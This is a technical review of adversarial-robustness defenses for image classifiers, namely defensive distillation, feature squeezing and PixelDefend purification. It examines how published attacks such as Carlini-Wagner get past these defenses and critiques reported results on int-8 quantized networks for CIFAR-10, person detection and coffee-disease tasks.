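Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large teacher network labels the training data with its probabilities, and a smaller student network learns from those labels. Papernot and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the student the same size as the teacher and aimed for robustness instead:

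1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at that temperature and record the probabilities, known as soft labels.
3. Train the student on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

Papernot et al. reasoned that soft labels carry more information than ordinary ones. The soft label for a badly written 7 might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1", which teaches the student that the two digits look alike. An ordinary label would push the student towards full confidence in "7". They expected training on soft labels to make the student's output change more smoothly around the training images, so that small perturbations would have less effect.

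In early tests, defensive distillation stopped most attacks. Papernot and colleagues used JSMA, which changes the most influential input values, to target a specific wrong class each time. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also worked against FGSM.

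Soft labels alone did not protect the network. When Papernot and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 1, JSMA still succeeded in 91% of attempts on MNIST and 92.78% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 rate fell to 67% at a temperature of 5 and 18.23% at 20.

### What the temperature does to the gradient

Suppose a network has three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. The derivative of the top probability F with respect to its own logit is F × (1 − F) / T. The table gives this derivative for the original logits and for logits 20 times as large.

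| Logits | Temperature | Probabilities | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.22 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 20 | 35.0%, 33.3%, 31.7% | 0.011 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 20 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.011 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 1 | almost 100%, 0.0000002%, almost 0% | 0.000000002 |

If the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature to 20 makes the derivative about 20 times smaller. Papernot and colleagues argued that the weights preserve this lower sensitivity after deployment, though they said the argument needed further formal analysis.

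But during training at a temperature of 20, the network learns logits about 20 times as large to reach the same probabilities. Each logit then changes about 20 times as much when the image changes, which cancels the smaller derivative. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the top probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit floating point rounds it to 1, and the computed derivative becomes 0.

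Multiplying every logit by 20 does not change which one is largest. If distillation did nothing else, the distilled network would classify every image as before and have the same adversarial examples.

Papernot and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as a sign of a smoother network. At a temperature of 20, the network's average confidence, counting each misclassified image as zero, was 81.06%. Its accuracy was 81.39%, so its confidence averaged nearly 100% on the images it classified correctly.

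### How Carlini and Wagner defeated it

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made three minor changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the logits before the softmax. The modified attack caused 96.4% of MNIST images to be misclassified as the target class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), confirmed that distillation inflates the logits. Their absolute values added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. The paper introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, which bypasses the softmax. It minimises the distortion plus a multiple of this function:

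f(x′) = max( largest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, −κ )

The constant κ sets how far the target class must lead before the attack stops increasing that lead. For logits of 40, 20 and 0, with the second class as the target, f is 20. Its gradient is +1 for the first logit and −1 for the second, the same as for logits of 2, 1 and 0, so large logits do not make this gradient vanish.

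The L0, L2 and L-infinity forms of the attack all succeeded on 100% of images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a randomly chosen target class, distillation raised the average L2 distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distortion nearly doubled.

They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the L2 distortion that the new attack needed barely correlated with temperature (−0.05). A higher temperature thus made JSMA fail without moving the adversarial examples farther from the original images.

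An attacker doesn't need the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner crafted examples that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified with high confidence. With κ = 40, all of them transferred to a distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough for nearly all to transfer.

FGSM still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they write that they do not know why.

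### Distilled networks after quantization

Costa and Pinto distilled their three full-precision networks at a temperature of 20 and then quantized them. The int-8 versions had clean accuracies of 82.6% on CIFAR-10, 82.9% on person detection and 95.0% on coffee diseases. These are 4.9, 8.1 and 2.0 points below the undefended int-8 networks, and quantization itself lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The loss for the person detector is probably overstated, as it was for PGD training. Estimated from the share of images that AutoAttack changed, the full-precision version's accuracy is about 86%, a loss of about 5 points.

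The logits stay inflated in the integer format. Multiplying all logits by 20 multiplies their quantization scale by 20 and leaves the stored integers unchanged. An attacker with the model file can read these integers before the softmax and use them to craft adversarial examples, while an attacker who sees only the final scores gets nearly 100% confidence for almost every image.

The table gives the distilled networks' adversarial accuracies (%) in the order float-32 / int-16 / int-8. As before, the first three attacks use transferred examples and the others are direct.

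| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Person detection | Coffee diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 65.1 / 65.2 / 65.7 | 68.4 / 69.2 / 69.7 | 91.2 / 91.3 / 91.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 0.0 / 0.5 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 5.0 |
| DeepFool | 8.6 / 47.4 / 75.8 | 14.3 / 70.2 / 78.1 | 3.5 / 12.1 / 49.4 |
| Square (L-infinity) | 71.0 / 72.5 / 85.5 | 79.5 / 82.0 / 87.0 | 86.5 / 90.0 / 95.5 |
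| Square (L2) | 50.0 / 50.0 / 80.0 | 54.5 / 58.0 / 88.5 | 30.5 / 33.5 / 77.5 |
| Boundary | 4.5 / 5.5 / 80.0 | not run | 2.5 / 2.0 / 3.0 |
| GeoDA | 5.0 / 7.0 / 3.0 | not run | 1.0 / 2.0 / 2.0 |

Accuracy stayed at 80.0% under the L2 version of Square because the attack missed adversarial examples that existed. Square could use an L2 distortion of up to 1 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner examples had an average distortion of 0.26 and fooled the same int-8 network 95% of the time, so nearly every image had an adversarial example, typically well within Square's limit.

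Square is already less effective against an undefended int-8 network because the output scores are coarse. When confidence is also close to 100%, most patches have no visible effect on those scores. This would also explain why the score rose from 50.0% in float-32 to 80.0% in int-8. Combined masking fits the evidence better than Costa and Pinto's explanation, which attributes such gains to the combined robustness of quantization and the defense.

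AutoAttack needs a separate argument because it can change each value by at most 0.004, which is less than the largest changes in the Carlini-Wagner examples. The next table compares distances for the full-precision CIFAR-10 networks. Its middle columns give the average L2 distortion of each attack's examples.

| Training | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
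| Undefended | 0.08 | 0.26 | 7.1% |
| Ensemble training | 0.08 | 0.25 | 5.3% |
| Distillation | 0.09 | 0.26 | 65.1% |
| PGD training | 0.42 | 0.66 | 69.3% |

Measured by DeepFool distance, the distilled network is about as fragile as the undefended one, yet its AutoAttack score is close to the PGD-trained network's. On the other two tasks, distillation even reduced the DeepFool distance, from 0.22 to 0.19 for person detection and from 0.80 to 0.61 for coffee. Yet the distilled int-8 coffee network scored 91.8% under AutoAttack, well above the PGD-trained version's 76.9%. Masking is the most plausible explanation for the disagreement between the two measures.

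It is less clear how distillation defeated AutoAttack. One of the attack's two PGD versions tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat when the softmax is saturated. The other uses a ratio of logit differences, in which any common factor cancels, so inflated logits should not affect it. Costa and Pinto adapted the original code to TensorFlow. If their code received probabilities instead of logits, both PGD versions would have had almost no gradient, but this is a guess.

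GeoDA's 3.0% is poor evidence of weakness on its own because the attack's average L2 distortion on the int-8 network was 4.32, or about 20 brightness levels per value, which is enough to fool most networks. The 5.0% under Carlini-Wagner is much stronger evidence because that attack's changes average only about 1.2 quantization steps.

The distilled network's 75.8% accuracy under DeepFool comes from rounding, as does the undefended network's 78.4%. Under the Boundary attack, the distilled network's accuracy is 4.5% in float-32 but 80.0% in int-8, which resembles the attack's failure on the ensemble-trained network.

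Distillation succeeds in 10 of the 19 int-8 tests by Costa and Pinto's 20-point criterion, and PGD training succeeds in 7. Counting successes therefore gives a defense credit for making attacks fail, and here it ranks distillation, the weaker defense, above PGD training.

### Small students of robust teachers

Adversarially robust distillation also uses a teacher and a student, but its protection comes from adversarial training. The teacher is a large, adversarially trained network, and the student is smaller and learns to match the teacher when the input is under attack. The usual measure of the mismatch between their probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

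KL = sum over classes of P_teacher × log(P_teacher / P_student)

Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If the student gives 65%, 25% and 10% on the clean image, the divergence is only 0.007. If an attack changes the student's output to 30%, 60% and 10%, the divergence rises to 0.37. Training only on clean images would not penalize this larger divergence. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that robust distillation includes adversarial examples in the divergence term, so the student has to learn to reduce it.

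Recent work mostly concerns which predictions the student should copy. An earlier method, RSLAD, uses the robust teacher's soft labels both to train the student and to generate the attacks. According to *CIARD* (2025), this improves robustness but leaves accuracy on clean images lower than with ordinary training. CIARD uses two teachers and keeps updating the robust one during training to balance accuracy on clean and attacked images.

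*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates two altered versions of each image within the same perturbation limit, one to attack the student and one to help the teacher. The teacher's loss on the helpful version must be no higher than on the clean image. The paper reports consistent robustness gains over strong earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under both white-box attacks and transferred examples.

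Robust distillation could suit microcontrollers because the large teacher stays on the training computer. It might ease the capacity problem of small networks, but a student smaller than its teacher can still be too large for a chip with a few megabytes of flash. Costa and Pinto did not test robust distillation, so their study does not show how much robustness an eight-layer student would gain.

Conversion to int-8 is probably not the main obstacle, since PGD-trained networks stayed robust after it. But robust distillation can also use a softmax temperature, and a student trained at a high temperature and deployed at 1 could have inflated logits, as a defensively distilled one does. Tests of such a student should therefore include an attack on its logits.

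## Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels in an image and the differences between neighbouring pixels before the network classifies it. In Costa and Pinto's tests, it raised the int-8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 70.6%, but the int-8 coffee network's only from 9.5% to 14.4%. These attacks were not designed to counter the squeezing, and attacks that are can defeat it with small changes to the image.

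### Colour-depth reduction and median smoothing

As Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued, images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, and the surplus gives an attacker more ways to perturb them. Their first operation, colour-depth reduction, rounds each value between 0 and 1 to one of 2^i levels, where i is the number of bits:

squeezed value = round(value × (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

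Reducing an ordinary image to 4-bit depth cuts its 256 brightness levels to 16: 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255.

Median smoothing slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. The table shows what each operation does to the middle pixel of a 3×3 patch under two attacks, one that shifts every pixel by 4 levels and one that changes only the middle pixel.

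| | Clean | Small changes everywhere | One large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 100, 102, 101 | 104, 98, 105 | 100, 102, 101 |
| Middle row | 99, 103, 100 | 95, 107, 96 | 99, 200, 100 |
| Bottom row | 101, 98, 102 | 105, 94, 106 | 101, 98, 102 |
| Middle pixel after reduction to 4 bits | 102 | 102 | 204 |
| Middle pixel after median smoothing | 101 | 104 | 101 |

Colour-depth reduction erases the small changes, because all nine values still round to 102, but it slightly enlarges the large change. Median smoothing removes the large change, since one extreme value among nine hardly affects the median. It leaves most of the small changes, because the attack raised five of the nine values in this patch, which was enough to raise the median.

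Xu and colleagues measured the same division of labour on a large full-precision CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the network's accuracy on clean images and on 100 images for each attack. The Carlini-Wagner attacks targeted a specific wrong class.

| Squeezing | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | Carlini-Wagner (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 15% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
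| 4 bits | 93.1% | 21% | 72% | 69% | 7% |
| 2×2 median | 89.3% | 38% | 83% | 84% | 88% |

The L0 attack makes large changes to a few pixels, so the median filter undoes most of them, while 4-bit rounding undoes almost none. The filter also did better than rounding against the other attacks, but it reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 5.5 points.

### What a coarser step adds to int-8 rounding

An int-8 network with an input step of 1/255 already reduces colour depth to 8 bits. Reducing it to 4 bits makes the step 17 times as large, but does more than raise the threshold below which changes disappear.

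Clean 8-bit images lie exactly on the int-8 grid, so int-8 rounding always erases a change of less than half a step. Rounding to 4 bits can enlarge a small change, because clean values can fall between the 4-bit levels. For example, 110 rounds to 102 and 111 rounds to 119, so an attacker who raises a pixel from 110 to 111 changes its rounded value by 17. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) also warns that an inefficiently built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation.

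Only 15 of the 256 possible values sit just below such a cutoff. If an attack raises every value by one level, and the values are spread evenly, about 6% of them jump by 17 levels after rounding, and the rest round to the same value as they would have without the attack. The average change is still about one level, but it now comes from scattered large changes, which a median filter removes. This may be why rounding and median filtering work well together when the rounding comes first.

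With the coarser rounding, the network's bit width has little effect on accuracy. On DeepFool's CIFAR-10 examples, accuracy without squeezing ranged from 6.6% in float-32 to 78.4% in int-8, while the float-32, int-16 and int-8 networks scored 81.4%, 81.3% and 81.1% with squeezing.

### Cleaning the image or detecting the attack

A developer can use squeezing to clean the image and have the network classify only the squeezed copy, or have it classify both the original and the squeezed copy and treat a large disagreement as a sign of attack. Xu and colleagues proposed the second use. They advised against relying on a squeezer alone, because an attacker can exploit it. With 1-bit rounding, for instance, an image made of the values 0.49 and 0.51 looks uniformly grey to a person but can become any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

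The feature squeezing detector adds up the absolute differences between the network's class probabilities for an image and for its squeezed copy, which gives a score from 0 to 2. If the network gives three classes 90%, 5% and 5% on a clean image, and 85%, 10% and 5% on its squeezed copy, the score is 0.1. If an attacked image gets 10%, 85% and 5%, and its squeezed copy gets 80%, 15% and 5%, the score is 1.4. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. The developer sets the detection threshold so that at most 5% of clean training images exceed it.

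On CIFAR-10, a detector with 5-bit rounding, a 2×2 median filter and a filter that averages similar patches across the image caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples but also flagged 4.9% of clean images. At that rate, a device that classifies one image per second would raise about three false alarms a minute.

The detector caught only 20.8% of successful FGSM examples and 55.0% of those from an iterated version of FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspect that the rates are low because these attacks make larger perturbations, but that does not fit the iterated attack. Its average L2 distortion was 0.37, compared with 0.45 for an L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack that the detector caught 98.1% of the time. The iterated attack keeps raising the network's error as far as its perturbation limit allows, which may make its examples harder to undo by squeezing.

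Detection also depends on small differences between probabilities, which an int-8 network may be unable to represent. The threshold for handwritten digits was 0.0029, but an int-8 output with 256 levels between 0 and 1 has steps of about 0.0039. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 would not have this problem.

Costa and Pinto describe the detector but tested cleaning: they placed the squeezer in front of each network and measured accuracy. They used these settings:

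| Task | Colour depth | Median window |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 2×2 |
| Person detection | 8 bits | 6×6 |
| Coffee diseases | 8 bits | 2×2 |

The images already have 8 bits per colour, so on person detection and coffee diseases, squeezing gave the int-8 networks only median smoothing. The paper labels these depths as settings for full-precision networks and lists no others for the integer versions. But squeezing lowered the clean accuracy of all three CIFAR-10 networks by about 4.5 points, which suggests that they used the same settings.

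### Results on the int-8 networks

The table gives the int-8 networks' accuracies. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack examples came from the undefended full-precision networks, and the other examples from the undefended int-8 networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, squeezed | Person detection, squeezed | Coffee, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 83.0% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
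| AutoAttack | 9.8% | 70.6% | 95.3% | 14.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 5.6% | 71.4% | 93.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepFool | 78.4% | 81.1% | 96.9% | 63.5% |
| Square (L2) | 67.8% | 73.8% | 94.0% | 68.8% |
| Square (L-infinity) | 82.3% | 80.4% | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| Boundary | 6.5% | 82.5% | not run | 75.5% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% | 75.0% | not run | 50.0% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing made the biggest difference against attacks that had broken the undefended int-8 network. It changed little against DeepFool and the L-infinity version of Square, which had mostly failed on that network.

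### Why squeezing failed on the coffee images

Costa and Pinto attribute the poor coffee results to the number of perturbed pixels. Coffee images are much larger, so attacks change more pixels, and a median filter cannot restore a pixel whose neighbours are also distorted.

But a median filter works on one window at a time, so the share of changed pixels should matter more than their number. The distortion figures imply that the coffee images are 224×224 pixels. AutoAttack changed about 91% of the values in a coffee image and 99% in a CIFAR-10 image. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 images were harder to filter, yet squeezing worked on them.

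The Boundary attack is also a problem for the explanation. The next table compares five attacks on the int-8 coffee network. The average change is the root-mean-square change per value.

| Attack | Values changed | Average change in int-8 steps | Undefended | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 91% | 1.9 | 9.5% | 14.4% |
| DeepFool | 82% | 0.5 | 40.6% | 63.5% |
| Square (L-infinity) | 18% | 0.9 | 78.7% | 82.4% |
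| Boundary | 96% | 16.8 | 1.0% | 75.5% |
| GeoDA | 88% | 20.7 | 4.5% | 50.0% |

The Boundary attack changed more values than AutoAttack and changed them about nine times as much, yet feature squeezing undid most of Boundary's adversarial examples. Costa and Pinto attribute this to colour-depth reduction. In their view, it removes the small changes Boundary makes, whereas white-box attacks use exact gradients to make larger changes to the pixels that matter most.

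Their own settings and measurements contradict this. The 8-bit colour depth used for coffee images cannot remove changes that average 17 levels. The largest single change was also far bigger for Boundary (0.29) than for AutoAttack (about 0.01).

The Boundary attack's examples are probably easy to undo for two other reasons. They lie just across the decision boundary, so removing part of the perturbation is enough to restore the correct label, whereas AutoAttack pushes its examples well past the boundary. The Boundary attack also takes random steps, which leave neighbouring pixels with unrelated changes that a median partly cancels. GeoDA builds its perturbations from smooth wave patterns, so neighbouring pixels change together and the median changes with them. This would explain why, against the full-precision coffee network, GeoDA's examples survived squeezing more often than Boundary's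 even though their average distortion was smaller.

The difference between tasks may come mostly from the settings. A 2×2 window on a CIFAR-10 image and a 6×6 window on a person-detection image each span one sixteenth of the image's width, but a 2×2 window on a coffee image spans less than one hundredth. Squeezing also left the coffee images' colour depth unchanged, and AutoAttack's limit was 0.009 instead of 0.004. The coffee network's clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points with squeezing, which also suggests that squeezing changed the images very little.

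Costa and Pinto chose the feature squeezing settings that worked best against PGD. They list PGD perturbation limits of 0.0002 to 0.0008, at most a fifth of an int-8 step. Rounding to 8 bits erases changes that small without any smoothing, so the tuning may not have revealed that the filter was too weak for stronger attacks. A wider window might do better on coffee images but reduce clean accuracy.

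### The person detector's unexplained gain

The squeezed int-8 person detector has a clean accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 91.0% without squeezing. The full-precision version has a similar gain, from 91.3% to 97.0%, so int-8 rounding is not the cause of the gain.

A real improvement of this size is unlikely. Xu and colleagues put median filters in front of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, and its accuracy on 224×224 photographs fell from 69.7% to 65.4% with a 2×2 window and to 62.1% with a 3×3 window. A 6×6 window on a 96×96 image blurs far more of the picture, and the detector had not been trained on blurred images.

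Different test images are a more plausible explanation. With squeezing, all six of the detector's scores under the Square attack are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 images. One of the undefended scores is 45.3%, which is impossible with 500 images. The PGD-trained detector's figures also seemed to mix different sets of images.

The sample may also have contained mostly one class. If heavy blurring made the detector predict that class for nearly every image, its accuracy would be close to the class's share of the sample, with or without an attack. That would fit the unusually steady results, which stay between 92.0% and 97.0% across every attack and precision. Separate accuracies for images with and without a person would test this. Until someone repeats the experiment on matched images, the person-detection scores are weak evidence that squeezing works.

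### Attacks designed to survive squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each operation and then the detector, with full knowledge of the defense. They used a Carlini-Wagner attack and adapted it as follows:

- For median smoothing, they made the filter part of the network. A median has a usable gradient, because the output follows whichever pixel currently holds the middle value.
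- For colour-depth reduction, they searched on the network without the rounding. After each step, they checked whether the rounded image also fooled the network, and they restarted the search from several random points.
- For the detector, they used gradients from the original and smoothed copies together. They kept only examples whose detection score was low enough to pass.

The attacks succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried, with these average distortions:

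| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median smoothing | 100% | 0.205 |
| 3-bit colour depth | 100% | 0.945 |
| Detector using both | 100% | 0.601 |

Median smoothing gave no protection against an attacker who knew about it, although it was the better of the two operations in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Colour-depth reduction forced the attacker to make larger changes, but the figure of 0.945 probably overstates its effect. An example that passes the detector must get similar predictions on all the copies, including the 3-bit one, so it will nearly always fool the network after 3-bit rounding too. The detector's average of 0.601, about 2.8 brightness levels per value, is therefore closer to the distortion an attacker needs. The detector also rated the attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones, with an average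 score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

These were full-precision networks. Against a squeezed int-8 network, the attacker would also have to account for the network's rounding, which could erase some of the smallest changes. The attacker could include that rounding in the same check after each step.

An attacker does not need to know about feature squeezing to get past it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran ordinary attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and raised only κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead, to produce more confident misclassifications. The table shows how often the untargeted adversarial examples evaded the three-squeezer detector.

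| κ | Carlini-Wagner success | L2 distortion | EAD success | L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

Xu and colleagues used a κ of 10, so their high detection rates partly reflect a mild attack. However, attackers who don't know about the defense need more distortion to evade it. He and colleagues achieved complete success with an average distortion of 0.601, while Sharma and Chen needed about three times as much with an iterated version of FGSM and more than four times as much with Carlini-Wagner or EAD, although the two detectors were not identical. A distortion of 2.83 changes each pixel value by about 13 brightness levels on average, which may be visible in a small image.

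### The reply to the adaptive attacks

Xu and colleagues reran the attack by He and colleagues on their own handwritten-digit network, with a much stricter detection threshold. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% when any wrong class counted as success, and to 24% when the attack aimed for the least likely class. They added that many of the successful images were so distorted that a person would notice. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for digits, at most 1% of the attacks succeeded.

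The clipping result probably overstates robustness. The attack appears to have searched for perturbations without a limit, and these were clipped only afterward. An attack that searches within the limit from the start would probably succeed more often.

They also made the defense unpredictable by choosing the cutoff between black and white at random near 0.5. This reduced the success rate of attacks aiming for any wrong class from 68% to 17%. When the attacker searched for images that worked at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, the rate rose to 46.5%, with an average L2 distortion of 3.63 instead of 2.80.

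All of these experiments used handwritten digits, which are almost black and white already and so lose little to 1-bit rounding. They also tested the detector, so they do not show that cleaning the input works by itself, which is the use that Costa and Pinto tested. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the original warning that squeezing alone is not a reliable defense.

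### Simpler detectors and combinations

Some variants are easier to fit on a small device. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports a detection accuracy of 87.5% on CIFAR-10. According to He and colleagues, the note's detector compares the original image only with a smoothed copy, so the network runs twice per image instead of three or four times.

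Another method, which *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* attributes to Liang and colleagues, adapts the strength of the rounding and smoothing to the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. It flags an image if squeezing changes the predicted class. Comparing classes instead of probabilities would suit an int-8 network with coarse scores, but the method would miss an adversarial example whose predicted class stays the same after squeezing.

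None of these methods is likely to stop an adversarial patch. Most 2×2 windows inside a 6×6 patch contain only the attacker's pixels, so the median is one of those pixels.

For chips with DSP instructions, Costa and Pinto suggest combining squeezing with PGD or Sinkhorn training, but they did not test the combination. Xu and colleagues tested a similar combination on handwritten digits. With perturbations of up to 0.4, beyond the training limit of 0.3, a PGD-trained network kept 14.8% accuracy and an ordinary network with 1-bit rounding kept 87.6%. Together, the two defenses kept 94.2%. The attacks were not designed to account for the rounding, so an adaptive attacker would probably reduce accuracy considerably more.

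## Purifying the input with a generative model

Like feature squeezing, purification cleans each image before the network classifies it, but it uses a learned model of ordinary images instead of fixed rules. Costa and Pinto tested a purifier called PixelDefend, which raised the int-8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 55.2%, about 15 points less than feature squeezing achieved. An attack designed to defeat the purifier reduced a full-precision network's accuracy to 9%. Later purifiers use diffusion models, which are more powerful but slow even on a phone.

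### Moving an image back towards the training data

A classifier can fail on images unlike those it was trained on. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) argued in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples are images of this kind. To test this, they trained PixelCNN, a generative model that gives any image a probability, on clean images only.

PixelCNN goes through an image row by row. For each colour value, it estimates the probability of all 256 possible levels from the values that came before. The probability of the whole image is the product:

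p(image) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ given x₁) × p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) × …

Adversarial examples typically had probabilities under the generative model several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean images. A developer can therefore detect attacks by comparing a new image's probability with those of the N training images. If T of them are no more probable than the new image, the chance that an ordinary image would rank so low is about (T + 1) / (N + 1). With T = 499 and N = 50,000, that is 1%.

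However, low probability cannot fully explain why adversarial examples work. Random noise of up to 8 brightness levels also pushed images outside the training distribution, but the classifier's accuracy only fell from 92% to 87%. PixelCNN was also much better at detecting changes that lower an image's probability than changes that raise it, so an attacker could look for adversarial examples with a high probability.

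### How PixelDefend chooses each value

The ideal purifier would find the most probable image within a fixed distance of the one it receives, but this search is too expensive to carry out exactly. When Song, Nowozin and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimiser, most runs made the image less probable. PixelDefend instead settles one value at a time:

1. Start in the top left corner with the first colour value, x.
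2. Allow replacements from x − ε to x + ε, without going below 0 or above 255.
3. Run PixelCNN on the partly purified image to get the probability of each level for this value.
4. Replace x with the most probable level in the allowed range.
5. Move to the next value and repeat until the whole image is done.

The classifier then receives the purified image and needs no retraining. For CIFAR-10, the limit ε was 16 levels. With a larger limit, purification can undo larger attacks, but it also alters clean images more, and an extremely large limit would turn every image into the same most probable picture.

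The next table shows what this procedure does to an attack that raises a value from 120 to 124. The example assumes that the earlier values are the same in both images and that the probability falls steadily on either side of PixelCNN's most probable level.

| Pixel | Value received | Allowed range | Most probable level | Purified value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth area, clean | 120 | 104 to 136 | 118 | 118 |
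| Smooth area, attacked | 124 | 108 to 140 | 118 | 118 |
| Sharp edge, clean | 120 | 104 to 136 | 90 | 104 |
| Sharp edge, attacked | 124 | 108 to 140 | 90 | 108 |

In the smooth area, the most probable level lies within both ranges, so the attack disappears. At the edge, it lies outside both, so PixelDefend picks the end of the range. That end moves with the attack, so the change of 4 levels remains. PixelCNN then uses the altered value to predict later values, which can spread the error.

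PixelDefend must set the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image one after another. Even with software that avoids repeated calculations, it processed only 3.6 images per second on a desktop graphics card.

### The original results

Song, Nowozin and colleagues attacked a large CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, changing each pixel by at most 2, 8 or 16 brightness levels. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack in each case.

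| Defense | 2 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with iterated FGSM | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| PixelDefend | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| PixelDefend and FGSM training | 81% | 69% | 56% |

PixelDefend lowered clean accuracy from 92% to between 85% and 88%. The paper lists a separate clean accuracy for each attack limit, although the limit cannot affect unattacked images. The 3-point spread therefore roughly shows how much these figures vary by chance or with differences in setup.

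A variant called Adaptive PixelDefend leaves an image unchanged if its probability under the generative model is above a threshold. Combined with FGSM training, this raised clean accuracy to 90%. But the researchers acknowledge that this version is no longer independent of the attack, because they chose the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks.

They tried to attack the purifier and classifier together by treating every purification step as a layer of one very deep network. The attack took about ten hours for 100 images, but the gradients became so small that it returned the images unchanged. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find. They also argued that a change that fools the purifier is unlikely to fool the classifier, and vice versa, because the two have independent weights.

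### Results on the int-8 network

Costa and Pinto put PixelDefend in front of their CIFAR-10 networks and tested it on the same adversarial examples as feature squeezing. Clean accuracy was 84.9% in int-8, compared with 87.5% without PixelDefend.

| Attack | int-8, undefended | float-32, purified | int-16, purified | int-8, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 78.4% | 77.2% | 77.4% | 83.2% |
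| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 5.6% | 53.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| AutoAttack | 9.8% | 39.4% | 39.6% | 55.2% |
| Square (L2) | 67.8% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Square (L-infinity) | 82.3% | 75.8% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| Boundary | 6.5% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 37.5% |

By the paper's 20-point criterion, PixelDefend protects the int-8 network against four of the seven attacks but fails against Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and GeoDA. Three of the four successes are weak evidence for the purifier, because the undefended int-8 network already met the criterion under DeepFool and both versions of Square, and PixelDefend added at most 4.8 points there. The clearest benefit among the four was against Boundary, where accuracy rose from 6.5% to 74.0%.

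With purified inputs, the int-8 network did almost 16 points better than the full-precision one under AutoAttack. Rounding the purified image cannot explain this, because PixelDefend's output already consists of whole 8-bit levels. The gain may come from rounding the attacked image before purification or from rounding inside the classifier. Costa and Pinto do not discuss the gain.

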